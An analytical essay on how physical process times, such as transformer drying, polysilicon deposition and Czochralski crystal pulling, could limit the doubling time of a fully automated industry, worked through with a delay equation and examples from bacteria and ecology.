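# Physical process times and how fast industry could replicate itself

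## What process times are and why they might limit machine replication

A process time is how long an industrial step takes once it has started, when physics or chemistry sets the pace and extra labour makes no difference. Drying a power transformer is a typical case. The transformer's windings are insulated with paper and pressboard, which contain about 5% water by weight when they reach the factory. Water weakens the insulation, so the maker tries to reduce it to below 0.5% before shipping. *Vapor phase transformer drying* (Steeves, 2016) describes the usual method, in which the maker seals the assembly in a vacuum chamber, heats it with a spray of hot solvent and pumps out the water vapour, often many litres of it. Extra workers cannot speed this up, because the water has to work its way out through the paper. Pfeiffer Vacuum, an equipment supplier, says drying takes days, or a week at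 most.

Many steps in industry, such as growing crystals, hardening concrete and shipping goods across oceans, take time that hiring more workers does not shorten. At present this hardly affects how fast industry as a whole expands, because new factories need workers and the supply of workers grows slowly. If machines did all the work, including building more machines, the shortage of workers would end, but these steps would still take time and might limit how fast industry could copy itself.

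In the debate about economic growth after full automation, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) raised the possibility that "intrinsic timescales" keep physical capital from accumulating arbitrarily fast, but judged this unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year, which is a doubling every 2.6 years. Later estimates are faster. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots could at first double in number in about a year, given today's physical technology and abundant AI labour to run it. One of their two methods divides US manufacturing's annual output by the value of its plant and equipment. The result is about a half, which suggests two years per doubling, and they shorten this because they guess that AI management would make the same plant much more productive. Their appendix also gives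 "a few years". Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US input-output tables, the government's accounts of what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that output could double roughly every year, and in well under two years even with construction delays.

Davidson and Hadshar treat the time it takes to build a factory as a small correction, since ambitious factories have been built in under a year. That seems fair if the doubling time (the time in which the whole stock of machines and plants doubles) is two years. It seems much less fair at five months, because they estimate that new factories would then have to be built in weeks, at a very large extra cost. Binder finds a similar problem in Part 4 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which works out how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to build it. As that time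 shrinks towards days, supply chain delays become the binding limit. Process times therefore matter more the faster one expects industry to grow for other reasons.

### Process time, cycle time and lead time

Many of the durations that people quote for industrial goods are cycle times or lead times rather than process times. Cycle time is the time an item spends in a production line, including every step and the waiting between steps. Lead time runs from order to delivery, so it also includes queues, permits and backlogs. Drying a large power transformer takes days, and Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that making the whole transformer takes about three months. The average lead time for American buyers is about ten times as long, at 128 weeks, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, cited in Power Magazine.

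Most of the rest of the wait for a transformer is time spent in a queue, as recent history makes fairly clear. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft from a council that advises the US government on infrastructure, puts the wait at months in 2020 and two to four years by 2024. One US factory disclosed a wait of five years. Demand had grown, while physical steps such as drying the paper insulation took no longer than before. According to pv magazine USA (2026), demand rose between 2019 and 2025 by 116% for substation transformers and by 274% for the units that connect power stations to the grid, while raw materials ran short. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits, over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. Such differences are normal for a queue, because the wait depends on when and where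 the buyer orders.

Factories show a similar gap. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds that building a new plant can take as little as six to nine months in China but takes two years or more in most Western countries. Concrete hardens at the same rate in both places, so the difference must come mostly from permits, contracts, working hours and the supply of builders. The paper does not break down the Western figure, and how much of it is due to permits remains open.

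Queues still matter, because they form when demand exceeds capacity, and adding capacity means building new plants, which have process times of their own. In an industry that doubled every year, somebody would have to start building the next transformer factory well before the orders arrived. Binder's calculation assumes that this happens, so it leaves out backlogs. For the fully automated case, it also removes all regulatory time and cuts physical durations to the fastest that anyone has demonstrated. This leaves a few processes with minimum times, including curing furnace linings, hardening concrete, conditioning catalysts and growing living things. The method is a reasonable way to find the maximum rate of growth, but it is probably too optimistic as a forecast of the first few years.

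### Three rules

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates the number of items in a line to the time each one spends there:

work in progress = throughput × latency

Throughput is output per unit of time. Latency is the delay between spending resources on an item and the item becoming productive. A factory that finishes two transformers a week, each after 13 weeks in the building, holds 2 × 13 = 26 unfinished transformers at any moment. If drying takes one of the 13 weeks, two of the 26 are always drying, so the factory needs two drying chambers. To finish four a week, it needs four chambers and room for 52 transformers, but each transformer still takes 13 weeks.

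Parallel running therefore gets round a process time as far as throughput goes, and the price is capital: the extra chambers, and the half-built goods that earn nothing yet. A factory with steady output pays that price once. An industry that keeps copying itself pays it again at every doubling, and whatever is still in progress cannot yet help to make the next generation. This does not mean that a one-year delay allows only one doubling a year, because a machine may have several copies under way at once; the growth equation in the next section gives the actual effect. (Little's law also assumes a line that is neither filling up nor emptying. In a growing industry more items start each week than finish, so the simple product is only approximate.)

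The Arrhenius equation, after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, gives the speed of a reaction at a given temperature:

rate = A × e^(−E/RT)

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), E is the activation energy, which is the energy barrier molecules must overcome to react, and A is a constant for the particular reaction. Because temperature is in the exponent, a small rise in temperature can speed up the reaction a lot. With an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, warming from 20 °C to 30 °C roughly doubles the rate. The effect is smaller at higher temperatures, so warming from 110 °C to 120 °C increases the rate by about 50%.

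Engineers usually try heat first to speed up a slow step, but heat also speeds up unwanted reactions, which limits how much they can use. Drying is again an example. Steeves notes that heat makes water diffuse faster through paper, but the materials often cannot go above 120 °C, and heat helps break down the cellulose in the paper. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that drying has an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole and the paper's decay has one of 100. Raising the temperature from 110 °C to 120 °C then cuts the drying time by a third but makes the paper decay 2.2 times as fast, so the paper suffers about 50% more damage by the time it is dry. When the harmful reaction has the higher activation energy, as in this example, the total damage keeps rising with temperature even though the step takes less time.

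The third rule concerns thickness. Heat moving through a solid, or atoms and molecules diffusing through it, take a time of roughly

t ≈ L²/D

where L is the distance they have to cover and D is the diffusivity, a measure of how readily they move in that material. A diffusing molecule wanders at random, and much of its motion cancels out, so that getting twice as far takes four times as many steps. If a pressboard part 8 mm thick needs four days to dry, a 4 mm part needs one day and a 2 mm part six hours. Rindlisbacher and von Ah (2005), in *Cut and dry*, an article from the equipment maker ABB, accordingly recommend thinner insulation parts wherever possible, and suggest drying thick sections separately beforehand.

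For molecules and atoms in a solid, the diffusion coefficient D usually rises with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation, so a designer can shorten the diffusion time by heating the material or by making it thinner. Making it thinner avoids heat damage, but it does not work for products that need to be thick, such as a foundation that has to carry a load.

### Five questions for each case

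The same five questions apply to every slow step in the sections that follow. Transformer drying shows how they work.

1. What sets the duration? It may be diffusion, a chemical reaction, the speed of a ship, or only habit and the price of haste. In drying it is the movement of water through paper, together with the supply of heat to evaporate it. If the heat runs short, the insulation cools as the water leaves and the drying can stall.

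2. Does the step occupy a costly machine? An occupying delay ties up equipment for as long as it lasts. In a waiting delay only the item waits, as on a ship or in a curing yard. Drying occupies a vacuum chamber. Rindlisbacher and von Ah describe a way to dry smaller power transformers inside their own tanks, which frees the chamber but still ties up the pumps and the power supply.

3. Does it run in parallel? Drying does, at the cost of more chambers. A series of tests does not if each one depends on the result of the one before.

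4. What does forcing it cost? The cost may be energy, damaged material, lower yield or a shorter working life. With drying it is mainly the condition of the paper, which is why the controls watch for hot spots in the windings.

5. Can a redesign remove it? Often a redesign only shortens it. By ABB's figures, a small power transformer that needs about 80 hours in a hot-air oven dries in half that time if a low-frequency current heats the windings from within. For large transformers dried on site, the same current combined with a spray of hot oil draws out about 20 litres of water a day, against 2.5 for the older method of circulating hot oil. These are a seller's numbers, though the reason for the gain is sound, since the heat starts where the moisture is. A more radical option is to do without the oil and paper. Makers already cast the windings of some smaller transformers in solid resin,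 and then they have to wait for the resin to cure.

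## How a fixed delay changes a growth rate

The machines that enter service today were built by the machines that existed when work on them began. In a growing industry, there were fewer machines then than now, so a delay lowers the growth rate. This reduction is larger the faster the industry grows, and a short equation gives its size.

### The delay equation

Let K(t) be the stock of working machines and plants at time t, measured in years. Each unit of this capital makes k copies of itself a year, and each copy becomes productive after a delay of τ years. Suppose for now that all output goes into more copies and that nothing wears out. Work on the copies that enter service at time t began τ years earlier, when the stock was K(t − τ), so the stock grows at the rate

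dK/dt = k × K(t − τ)

A stock that grows steadily at rate r follows K = e^(rt). Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by e^(rt) leaves

r = k × e^(−rτ)

The factor e^(−rτ) is the size of the earlier stock relative to the present one. Without a delay it equals one, and the growth rate is simply k. With a delay, r appears on both sides, because faster growth makes the earlier stock relatively smaller, which in turn holds growth back. Multiplying both sides by τ × e^(rτ) brings the unknowns together:

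rτ × e^(rτ) = kτ

Ordinary algebra cannot isolate r here, but mathematicians have a name for the function that does it. The Lambert function W takes a number x and returns the number w for which w × e^w = x. For example, W(1) is about 0.567, because 0.567 × e^0.567 comes to 1. The growth rate is therefore

r = W(kτ)/τ

and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by that.

The same equation appears in several fields. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) derives it for systems of interacting populations that all respond after the same delay. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) presents a version of economists' "time-to-build" growth model, following Bambi (2008), in which output depends on the capital that existed a fixed gestation period earlier. With no consumption and capital that lasts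 forever, this model reduces to the equation above. Binder also uses the equation as a one-sector illustration of a much larger model.

Doubling times in years, for a range of productivities and delays, come out as follows.

| Copies per year (k) | No delay | 6-month delay | 1-year delay | 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
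| 12 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Present-day production methods belong near the top of the table. Davidson and Hadshar's ratio of US manufacturing output to plant and equipment corresponds to a k of about 0.5. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a k of 0.79, before delays, for an automated economy running around the clock. The lower rows would need much better technology.

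Short delays slow growth only slightly. Differentiating the formula shows that one extra day of delay lengthens the doubling time by ln 2/(1 + rτ) days. That is about 0.69 of a day when the delay is short. When k is 1, it is 0.44 of a day for a delay of one year and 0.34 for a delay of three years. In an industry that would otherwise double in a little over eight months, an extra week in a curing yard adds about five days to the doubling time.

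### Doubling faster than the delay

Because a machine can have several copies under way at once, the stock can double in less time than a single copy takes. The doubling time equals the delay when rτ = ln 2, and putting this into the equation gives

kτ = ln 2 × e^(ln 2) = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

The stock doubles in less time than it takes to build a single copy if k is above 1.39 with a one-year delay, or above 0.46 with a three-year delay. Sources disagree about how long a new mine has to take, but even if every piece of capital took three years, as a slow mine might, an industry with k = 1 would double every two years.

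The price is a large amount of work in progress. For each unit in service there are e^(rτ) − 1 units on the way, which comes to exactly one at the threshold. With k = 1 and a one-year delay it is 0.76, and with k = 12 it is 5.4. (Little's law is only approximate in a growing industry, and this shows by how much. For k = 1 and one year, multiplying the delay by the rate at which copies finish gives 0.57, and multiplying it by the rate at which they start gives 1.)

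Higher productivity helps less and less once the delay is longer than the doubling time. To fit n doublings into one delay, kτ has to equal n × ln 2 × 2^n, which grows very fast with n. With a one-year delay, doubling every six months requires a k of 5.5 per year, and doubling every four months requires 17. Ten doublings a year would require about 7,100, so each machine would have to produce the equivalent of itself every 74 minutes, with each copy starting work a year later.

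The growth rate rises roughly with the logarithm of k. With a one-year delay, raising k from 10 to 100 shortens the doubling time from 4.8 months to 2.5, and raising k to 1,000 shortens it to 1.6. Without the delay, k = 100 would mean doubling every two and a half days. The equation sets no absolute minimum doubling time, but it implies that one below about a fifth of the delay is very hard to reach.

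All this depends on what one counts as the delay, since a factory that takes a year to build does not absorb its whole cost on the first day. If the builders spend evenly over a construction time b, the equation becomes

e^(rb) = 1 + kb

With k = 1 and b = 1 year, r is ln 2 and the doubling time is exactly one year. A single half-year delay gives nearly the same doubling time, 0.99 years, so Binder's shortcut of counting about half the construction time is a good approximation. It is less accurate for items installed near the start or end of construction, since the delay is nearly the full construction time for foundations and almost zero for instruments installed in the last week.

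Wear slows growth, but a delay usually lengthens the doubling time by about the same proportion as it would without wear. If a fraction d of the stock wears out each year, the left-hand side of the delay equation becomes r + d. With wear of 10% a year and k = 1, a one-year delay raises the doubling time from 0.77 to 1.38 years. A delay can have a far larger effect on a stock that barely replaces itself. *Delayed reproduction has unexpected effects on population growth and structure* (Caswell, 2026) cites a human example that the demographers Dublin and Lotka published in 1925. Using US figures for 1920, they found that having every child five years later would cut the population's growth rate from 0.55% to 0.36% a year. The doubling time would rise from 126 to 193 years.

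### One slow component

So far every piece of capital has had the same delay. More often, most of a factory's equipment is ready fairly quickly while one component takes years. Suppose that a component with no substitute makes up a share s of the cost of capital and that its makers must start it τ years before it is needed, while everything else arrives at once.

For each unit of capital in service, the rest of the equipment takes r(1 − s) of yearly output. The slow component takes s × r × e^(rτ), because its makers must already be producing for the larger industry that will exist τ years later. The two together use up all the output:

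k = r × (1 − s + s × e^(rτ))

When s is 1, this reduces to the original equation. With s at 1%, a three-year delay and k at 1, the doubling time rises only from 0.69 to 0.78 years. It would be 1.98 years if all capital had the same delay. Manufacturers start about 14 slow components for every one that enters service, so these components absorb about an eighth of all output instead of the hundredth they would take without the delay, which an industry could sustain.

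At k = 12, the same component slows growth much more, lengthening the industry's doubling time from about three weeks to four months. The makers start more than 480 components for each one that enters service, and production of these components takes 83% of the industry's output.

In the comments under Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder doubts that computer chips would hold back an economy arranged for fast growth, since they are a small part of the capital it needs and producers can make up for long lead times by expanding the sector. The equation supports this at the growth rates Binder was discussing, but the argument fails once the expansion itself becomes the main expense. With a three-year delay, a 1% component takes half of all output when the doubling time is about five and a half months, and a 10% component does so at about eleven months.

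Averaging the delays overstates the growth rate. In the example, the average delay over all capital is 1% of three years, or 11 days. Putting that average into the original equation with k = 12 gives a doubling time of four weeks, but the correct answer is four months. Because e^(rτ) rises so steeply, one very long delay slows growth far out of proportion to its share of the cost. When there are many inputs, the equation needs a separate term for each, with that input's share and delay.

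Treating the slow component as indispensable is a strong assumption, though. By the same arithmetic, a substitute that arrives at once is worth buying if it costs less than e^(rτ) times as much as the slow component, which is about 14 times as much at k = 1 and 480 times at k = 12. Saving one doubling time justifies paying up to twice the price, so an industry that doubles every year should pay up to about 6% more to get an item a month sooner. Many delays that look fixed today exist because the slower method is cheaper at interest rates of a few per cent a year, and an industry growing this fast would pay to avoid them.

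### Delays that tie up a machine

Everything above concerns waiting delays. An occupying delay also lowers k. A growing crystal occupies its furnace, so if crystals grow more slowly, the same output requires more furnaces.

Take an industry with k = 1 in which furnaces make up a tenth of the capital and each batch stays in the furnace for a week. If the batch time goes up to two weeks, the industry needs twice as many furnaces. Capital per unit of output rises by a tenth, k falls to 0.91, and the doubling time grows by 25 days. An extra week of mere waiting would add about five. (If everything the industry makes has to pass through the furnaces, the longer batch costs those five days as well, since the goods also come out a week late.)

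The difference widens as the delay grows. With ten-week batches, the furnaces alone would cost as much as the industry's entire capital did before, k would be 0.53, and the doubling time would rise from 0.69 to 1.32 years. Nine extra weeks of waiting would raise it only to 0.80 years. Each additional week of waiting adds less to the doubling time as the industry slows down, while the increase from occupying a machine stays proportional to how long the machine is busy.

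The effect of an occupying delay therefore depends on the cost of the equipment multiplied by the time it is busy. If the vessel is cheap enough, the delay does little harm and acts like an ordinary wait. Drying a transformer in its own tank, for example, uses a cheaper vessel than drying it in a vacuum chamber. When the equipment is expensive, a modest saving in process time can be worth more than a large saving in shipping or storage time.

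### The first doubling

The doubling times in the table apply to an industry that has been growing steadily and already has the amount of work in progress that its growth rate requires. An industry that is just starting has no work in progress, so it completes no new capacity until the full delay has passed.

A single plant with k = 1 and a one-year delay works alone for the first year, because none of its copies is ready. The copies it began that year are finished at a steady rate during the second, so the stock takes two years to reach two plants. The second doubling takes 1.24 years and the third takes 1.22, which is where the doubling time settles. With a three-year delay, the first doubling takes four years and the next ones take about two years each.

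As long as kτ is at least 1, the first doubling takes τ + 1/k. Better machines can shorten only the 1/k term. With k = 100 per year and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes a year and four days, and later doublings take two and a half months.

A real industry already has some new capital in its pipeline, but the amount matches its past growth. An industry that has been growing at 3% a year with a three-year delay has new capital on the way equal to about 9% of its stock. If its managers suddenly devoted all output to making copies, the stock would still grow by only about 9% over the next three years, whatever the value of k.

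If a component is indispensable, expansion in this phase stops once those already on order have been used, even if they make up only 1% of the capital. Users can reduce the effect by running existing components for longer hours or moving them from less important work. Stockpiling also helps, and it is cheap for components that are a small share of the cost, provided that somebody sees the need years ahead.

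In an economy with many sectors, several delays may occur one after another before output first doubles. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* simulates the US economy converting to rapid growth. In that simulation, a half-year construction lag lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four, an increase of more than three times the lag. This is probably because machinery makers have to expand before anyone can build many more power stations. The second doubling takes about two years.

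### How a bacterium divides faster than it copies its chromosome

Organisms offer a check on some of this, because they copy themselves with delays that biologists can measure. With plenty of food, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can double about every 20 minutes. But in fast-growing cells, copying the single chromosome takes around 42 minutes, and the cell then needs another 14 to 22 minutes, depending on the strain, before it divides (Helmstetter 2023, *Fifty-Five Years of Research on B, C and D in Escherichia coli*). The whole process therefore takes about an hour, roughly three times the doubling time.

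Helmstetter and Stephen Cooper worked out how in 1968. Earlier attempts had relied on making a whole culture divide in step, which tended to disturb the cells' growth. They fed an ordinary growing culture a radioactive ingredient of DNA for a short time, attached the cells to a filter and pumped fresh medium through it. Whenever an attached cell divided, one daughter could wash off. The first daughters came from the cells that had been oldest when fed, and later ones came from progressively younger cells. The radioactivity of the daughters, in order of arrival, showed how much DNA cells of each age had been making. Helmstetter recalls that this method gave the pattern for slow-growing cells in only a few weeks, after years of attempts, and that the work with Cooper on fast-growing cells also went quickly.

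A fast-growing cell starts a new round of copying its chromosome before the last one has finished, so several rounds overlap. According to *DnaA and the timing of chromosome replication in Escherichia coli*, the time needed for copying and the time from the end of copying to division both stay roughly constant for all doubling times under an hour. Richer food makes rounds start more often without changing how long each one takes.

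If a strain doubles every 20 minutes and takes 58 minutes from the start of DNA copying to division, the round of copying that ends in a cell's division began during its grandmother's life. The delay spans 2.9 doublings, so about 7.5 rounds begin for every one that ends, which is the factor e^(rτ) from the delay equation.

*E. coli* shows that a fixed delay need not set a minimum doubling time. It is weaker evidence of how much a delay slows growth, because nobody can grow the same cell with instant DNA copying for comparison. DNA is also only a few per cent of the cell's dry mass, so half-finished copies take little extra material. *E. coli* is therefore a favourable example of the small-share case.

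A fixed delay also postpones changes in the rate of cell division. When experimenters move cells from poor food to rich, the cells gain mass faster at once but keep dividing at the old rate for about 65 minutes, according to *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*. The division rate cannot change until the first additional round of DNA copying has finished and the cell has divided. *Control and maintenance of mammalian cell size* explains that the cells get bigger in the meantime.

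### Breeding earlier or breeding more

An industry can grow faster by shortening its delays or raising its productivity. In 1965 the biologist Richard Lewontin studied the equivalent choice for species that colonise empty ground and benefit from multiplying quickly. He drew an idealised triangular curve of offspring against the mother's age, moved it to earlier and later ages, and calculated the growth rate each time. He concluded, in a passage Caswell quotes, that developing about 10% faster raises the growth rate roughly as much as doubling the number of offspring.

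*Life history strategies*, a set of teaching notes on ecology, reports that Lewontin's fruit flies from Brisbane produce more than four times as many offspring over a lifetime as those from Rabaul in Papua New Guinea, yet both populations grow at the same rate. This is possible only if the Rabaul flies have their offspring sooner.

The 10% rule doesn't carry over directly to factories. In the delay equation, cutting the delay by 10% raises growth as much as multiplying k by e^(0.1rτ), where r is the growth rate after the cut. For that to equal a doubling of k, rτ has to be about 6.9, which means ten doublings within one delay, or a thousandfold increase before the first offspring breed. Insects that lay hundreds of eggs come somewhere near this. An industry with k = 1 and a one-year delay is far below it, and a 10% cut in its delay is equivalent to raising k by only 6%. With k = 12 and a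 three-year delay, the equivalent rise is 33%.

Raising productivity and shortening the delay by the same small percentage increase the growth rate equally when rτ is 1, which happens at kτ = e, or about 2.7. With a one-year delay, raising productivity helps more until each unit of capital can make about 2.7 copies of itself a year, after which shortening the delay helps more.

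## Refining silicon and growing crystals

Solar cells and computer chips both start as crystals of very pure silicon. Making such a crystal from quartz takes about a week for solar cells and about a week and a half for chips. Nearly all of that time is spent depositing pure silicon from a gas in a reactor and then pulling a single crystal from a melt in a furnace. Both steps tie up costly equipment, so they are occupying delays.

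### From quartz to polysilicon

Production begins in an electric arc furnace, where carbon removes the oxygen from quartz at nearly 1,800 °C. The product, metallurgical-grade silicon, still contains 0.5% to 1.5% impurities. Single-crystal solar cells need silicon at least 99.9999999% pure, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why the Siemens process is still the prevailing technology to manufacture polysilicon*, and chips need silicon with up to a hundred times fewer impurities.

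Solid silicon is hard to purify thoroughly, so refiners convert it into a liquid compound. They react powdered silicon with hydrogen chloride at about 300 °C to make trichlorosilane, which boils at 32 °C, and distil it several times. Smelting, reaction and distillation all run continuously, and the material probably spends only hours in each. Refiners can increase output by building more columns.

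Turning liquid trichlorosilane back into solid silicon takes days. In the Siemens process, which the German companies Siemens and Wacker developed in the 1950s, operators stand thin silicon rods in a steel bell jar and heat them to about 1,100 °C with an electric current. They feed in hydrogen and trichlorosilane vapour, which react on the hot rods and deposit silicon. *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study for Wacker by the German solar institute Fraunhofer ISE, describes rods that start 20 mm thick and finish at 150 to 180 mm. Solar-grade rods grow at up to 1.9 mm an hour and electronic-grade rods at about 1 mm an hour.

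These rates could refer to the rod's radius or its diameter. At 1.9 mm an hour, a rod would reach 180 mm in 42 hours if the rate is for the radius and 84 hours if it is for the diameter. In *Where Will the Intel Ohio Chip Plant Get Their Pure Si?*, Yurko (2022) cites a manufacturer's figures for a reactor with the same top growth rate. It deposits 30 kg an hour and holds up to 3,700 kg, so a full run takes about 123 hours. Yurko, an engineer who worked on a large American polysilicon plant, also gives three to five days per batch, and the consultancy Thunder Said Energy gives 80 to 110 hours. All of these times are well over 42 hours, so the rate must be for the diameter. A solar-grade batch therefore takes three to five days, and an electronic-grade batch takes 130 to 160 hours, or five and a half to nearly seven days.

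Operators could stop the run earlier, but they would lose output. A thick rod has more surface than a thin one, so it gains weight faster. Stopping at a diameter of 128 mm instead of 180 mm would shorten the run by a third but halve the amount of silicon it yields.

Above about 1,100 °C, hotter rods grow only a little faster. Ramos, Filtvedt and colleagues (2015), in *Deposition reactors for solar grade silicon*, grew rods in a small laboratory reactor at about 1,000, 1,100 and 1,150 °C. The growth rates were 2.1, 3.4 and 3.9 micrometres a minute, so the last 50 °C added only 15%. All three rates are far below industrial ones because the gas was dilute and at low pressure. Hotter rods also radiate more heat, and Ramos and colleagues put the lowest energy use per kilogram at 1,100 to 1,150 °C. Yurko warns that above that range the silicon softens and the rods can break.

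A richer gas speeds up growth but makes the deposit less even, so makers of electronic-grade silicon dilute the trichlorosilane and accept about half the speed. Brailovsky and colleagues estimate that this raises the electricity for deposition from 35 to about 66 kWh per kilogram. The increase exactly matches the drop in growth rate, so the higher figure appears to be calculated by assuming constant power over a longer run, rather than measured. That assumption is fair, since the rods lose most of their heat by radiation, which continues as long as they are hot. Electronic grade also needs five distillations instead of three, although waste heat from the reactors can supply the extra two. The study's total for the whole process is 92 to 124 kWh per kilogram for electronic grade and 60 to 71 for solar grade.

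### Granules instead of rods

A Siemens reactor has to cool down before operators can open it and remove the rods, but they can collect silicon from a fluidised-bed reactor while it runs. A fluidised-bed reactor is an upright tube in which rising gas keeps tiny silicon particles afloat. Operators feed seed particles in at the top and a silicon-bearing gas, usually monosilane, at the bottom. Silicon builds up on the particles until they are too heavy to float and drop to the bottom, where operators draw them off.

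Each granule still takes time to grow, but the reactor holds granules of every age at once, so it delivers finished ones continuously. A kilogram of granules one millimetre across also exposes more than 200 times as much surface to the gas as a kilogram of rod 150 mm across, which helps to explain why the reactor can produce so much at only about 700 °C.

The Chinese producer GCL has reactors that each make over 5,000 tonnes a year and run for more than 200 days without stopping, according to TaiyangNews' *Energy And Scale Reshape Polysilicon Manufacturing*. That is about twenty times the output of Yurko's Siemens reactor, which would make about 260 tonnes a year if it never stopped. Ramos and colleagues put the energy use at 4 to 16 kWh per kilogram, compared with 45 to 80 for Siemens reactors at the time.

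Despite these advantages, the method spread slowly. In 2020 Bernreuter Research listed the obstacles: many patents, gas flows that are hard to scale up, silicon lost as dust, and the cost of a liner to stop the reactor wall from contaminating the granules. Fluidised beds still grew from 2% of solar-grade polysilicon in 2020 to 15% in 2024, according to figures that Brailovsky and colleagues cite from a later edition of Bernreuter's market survey. In 2020 Bernreuter had expected the Siemens process to strengthen its lead.

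Ramos and colleagues judged in 2015 that granules were less pure than rods, which made them less suitable for microelectronics. The large surface that speeds up deposition also gives impurities more places to settle, and a granule grown at too low a temperature can trap hydrogen. Producers have improved purity since then, but the granules' market share has grown in solar-grade silicon, and eliminating the batch process has so far done little for chips.

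### How fast a crystal can freeze

Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, and the boundaries between them impair solar cells and ruin chips. The usual way to make a single crystal is the Czochralski process. An operator melts polysilicon in a quartz crucible, touches a seed crystal to the surface, and slowly pulls the seed upwards while rotating it. Silicon freezes onto the seed and continues its atomic pattern. The operator first grows a thin neck, then widens the crystal to full diameter, pulls the long cylindrical body, and tapers off the end.

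The speed limit comes from the heat that silicon gives off as it freezes. Each kilogram releases a fixed amount L, the latent heat. If the crystal lengthens at speed v and has density ρ, every square metre of the freezing surface releases ρLv watts. This heat has to leave upwards through the solid crystal. The crystal conducts kₛG watts per square metre, where kₛ is its thermal conductivity and G is the temperature gradient just above the freezing surface. Some of that capacity goes on heat that flows in from the melt. The crystal grows fastest when this inflow is zero, and the balance is then

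v = kₛG/(ρL)

Near its melting point, silicon has a conductivity of about 22 W/(m·K), a density of about 2,330 kg/m³ and a latent heat of about 1.8 million J/kg. With a gradient of 3 K per millimetre, or 3,000 K/m,

v = 22 × 3,000/(2,330 × 1,800,000) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ m/s

which is 0.94 mm a minute. A crystal two metres long therefore takes about 35 hours, plus the time to melt the silicon and to start and finish the crystal.

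To pull a crystal faster, the furnace has to cool it more strongly without freezing the melt. Lan, Hsieh and Hsu (2009), in *Czochralski Silicon Crystal Growth for Photovoltaic Applications*, hung a molybdenum cone around the crystal to shield it from the glowing melt. This kept the crystal cooler, so they could pull it faster. Speeding up a slow step usually takes more energy, but the cone also reflected heat back into the melt, which cut heating power from about 105 to 75 kW. With better insulation as well, they reached an average pull speed of 80 mm an hour (1.3 mm a minute) at about 50 kW.

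Friedrich, Jung and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Considerations on the limitations of the growth rate during pulling of silicon* that an optimised cooler around a 210 mm crystal would allow it to grow at 1.8 mm a minute, and said that 2 mm a minute seemed feasible. At 1.8 mm a minute, two metres of crystal would take 18.5 hours to grow.

Thicker crystals have to grow more slowly. Doubling the diameter quadruples the heat released per millimetre of growth but only doubles the surface that sheds it, so the heat has to travel further up the crystal before it escapes. For a simple radiating rod, G is inversely proportional to the square root of the diameter. *Method for pulling a silicon single crystal*, a patent by von Ammon, Dornberger and colleagues granted to the wafer maker Wacker Siltronic in 1996, offers a rough check. Under the same cooled shield, the fastest acceptable speed was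 1.0 mm a minute for a four-inch crystal and 0.8 for a six-inch one, close to the 0.82 that the square-root rule predicts.

Steepening G eventually damages the crystal. Heat leaves through the sides, so the outside is cooler than the core and contracts more, which puts it under tension. The faster the heat leaves, the larger this difference becomes. The stress is roughly

σ ≈ E × α × ΔT

where E is the stiffness of the material, α its thermal expansion and ΔT the difference in temperature. With about 150 gigapascals for E and 4.5 millionths per kelvin for α, a difference of 10 K produces about 7 megapascals. Cold silicon would easily bear this, but near the melting point it is soft enough for planes of atoms to slip past each other. The slip leaves line-shaped faults, or dislocations, which multiply under stress until the single crystal is lost. The operator then has to start again.

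How much stress matters seems to depend on the crystal. Fraunhofer CSP, a German research centre, reports in *300 mm Silicon Mono Czochralski Crystals* that it has to grow 300 mm crystals more slowly than 200 mm ones to limit stress, and that the widening stage at the top is especially delicate. In Friedrich and colleagues' simulations of solar crystals, the limit was twisting rather than stress. Fast pulling made the freezing surface curve upwards, and once the curve was more than about 2 cm deep, the crystal tended to twist and lose its round shape.

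### Why chip crystals grow more slowly

A crystal can be free of dislocations and still be unfit for chips. As silicon freezes, some sites in the lattice stay empty (vacancies) and some extra atoms lodge between the sites (interstitials). *Silicon-pulling technology for 2000+* (Kim, 2000) cites simulations in which there are about 20% fewer interstitials than vacancies at the melting point, but the interstitials move about ten times faster. When an interstitial meets a vacancy, the extra atom fills the empty site. As the crystal cools, whichever kind is left over gathers into clusters.

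In 1982 the physicist Vladimir Voronkov showed that the ratio v/G determines whether vacancies or interstitials remain in the crystal. The crystal carries both away from the melt as it moves at speed v, which favours vacancies because they are more numerous. The temperature gradient G also makes both diffuse in from the freezing surface, and interstitials diffuse faster. At a critical ratio the two effects balance and very few of either remain. Above it, vacancies collect into tiny voids, which leave pits in the finished wafer and weaken the thin insulating layers in a chip. Too far below it, interstitials form large dislocation loops.

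Kim gives the critical ratio as 0.138 mm² per minute per kelvin, and von Ammon and colleagues use 0.13. The heat balance allows a ratio of up to kₛ/(ρL), which is about 0.31 in the same units. A crystal at the critical ratio therefore grows at less than half the speed that heat removal alone would allow. With G at 3 K per millimetre, it grows at 0.41 mm a minute, so growing two metres takes 80 hours.

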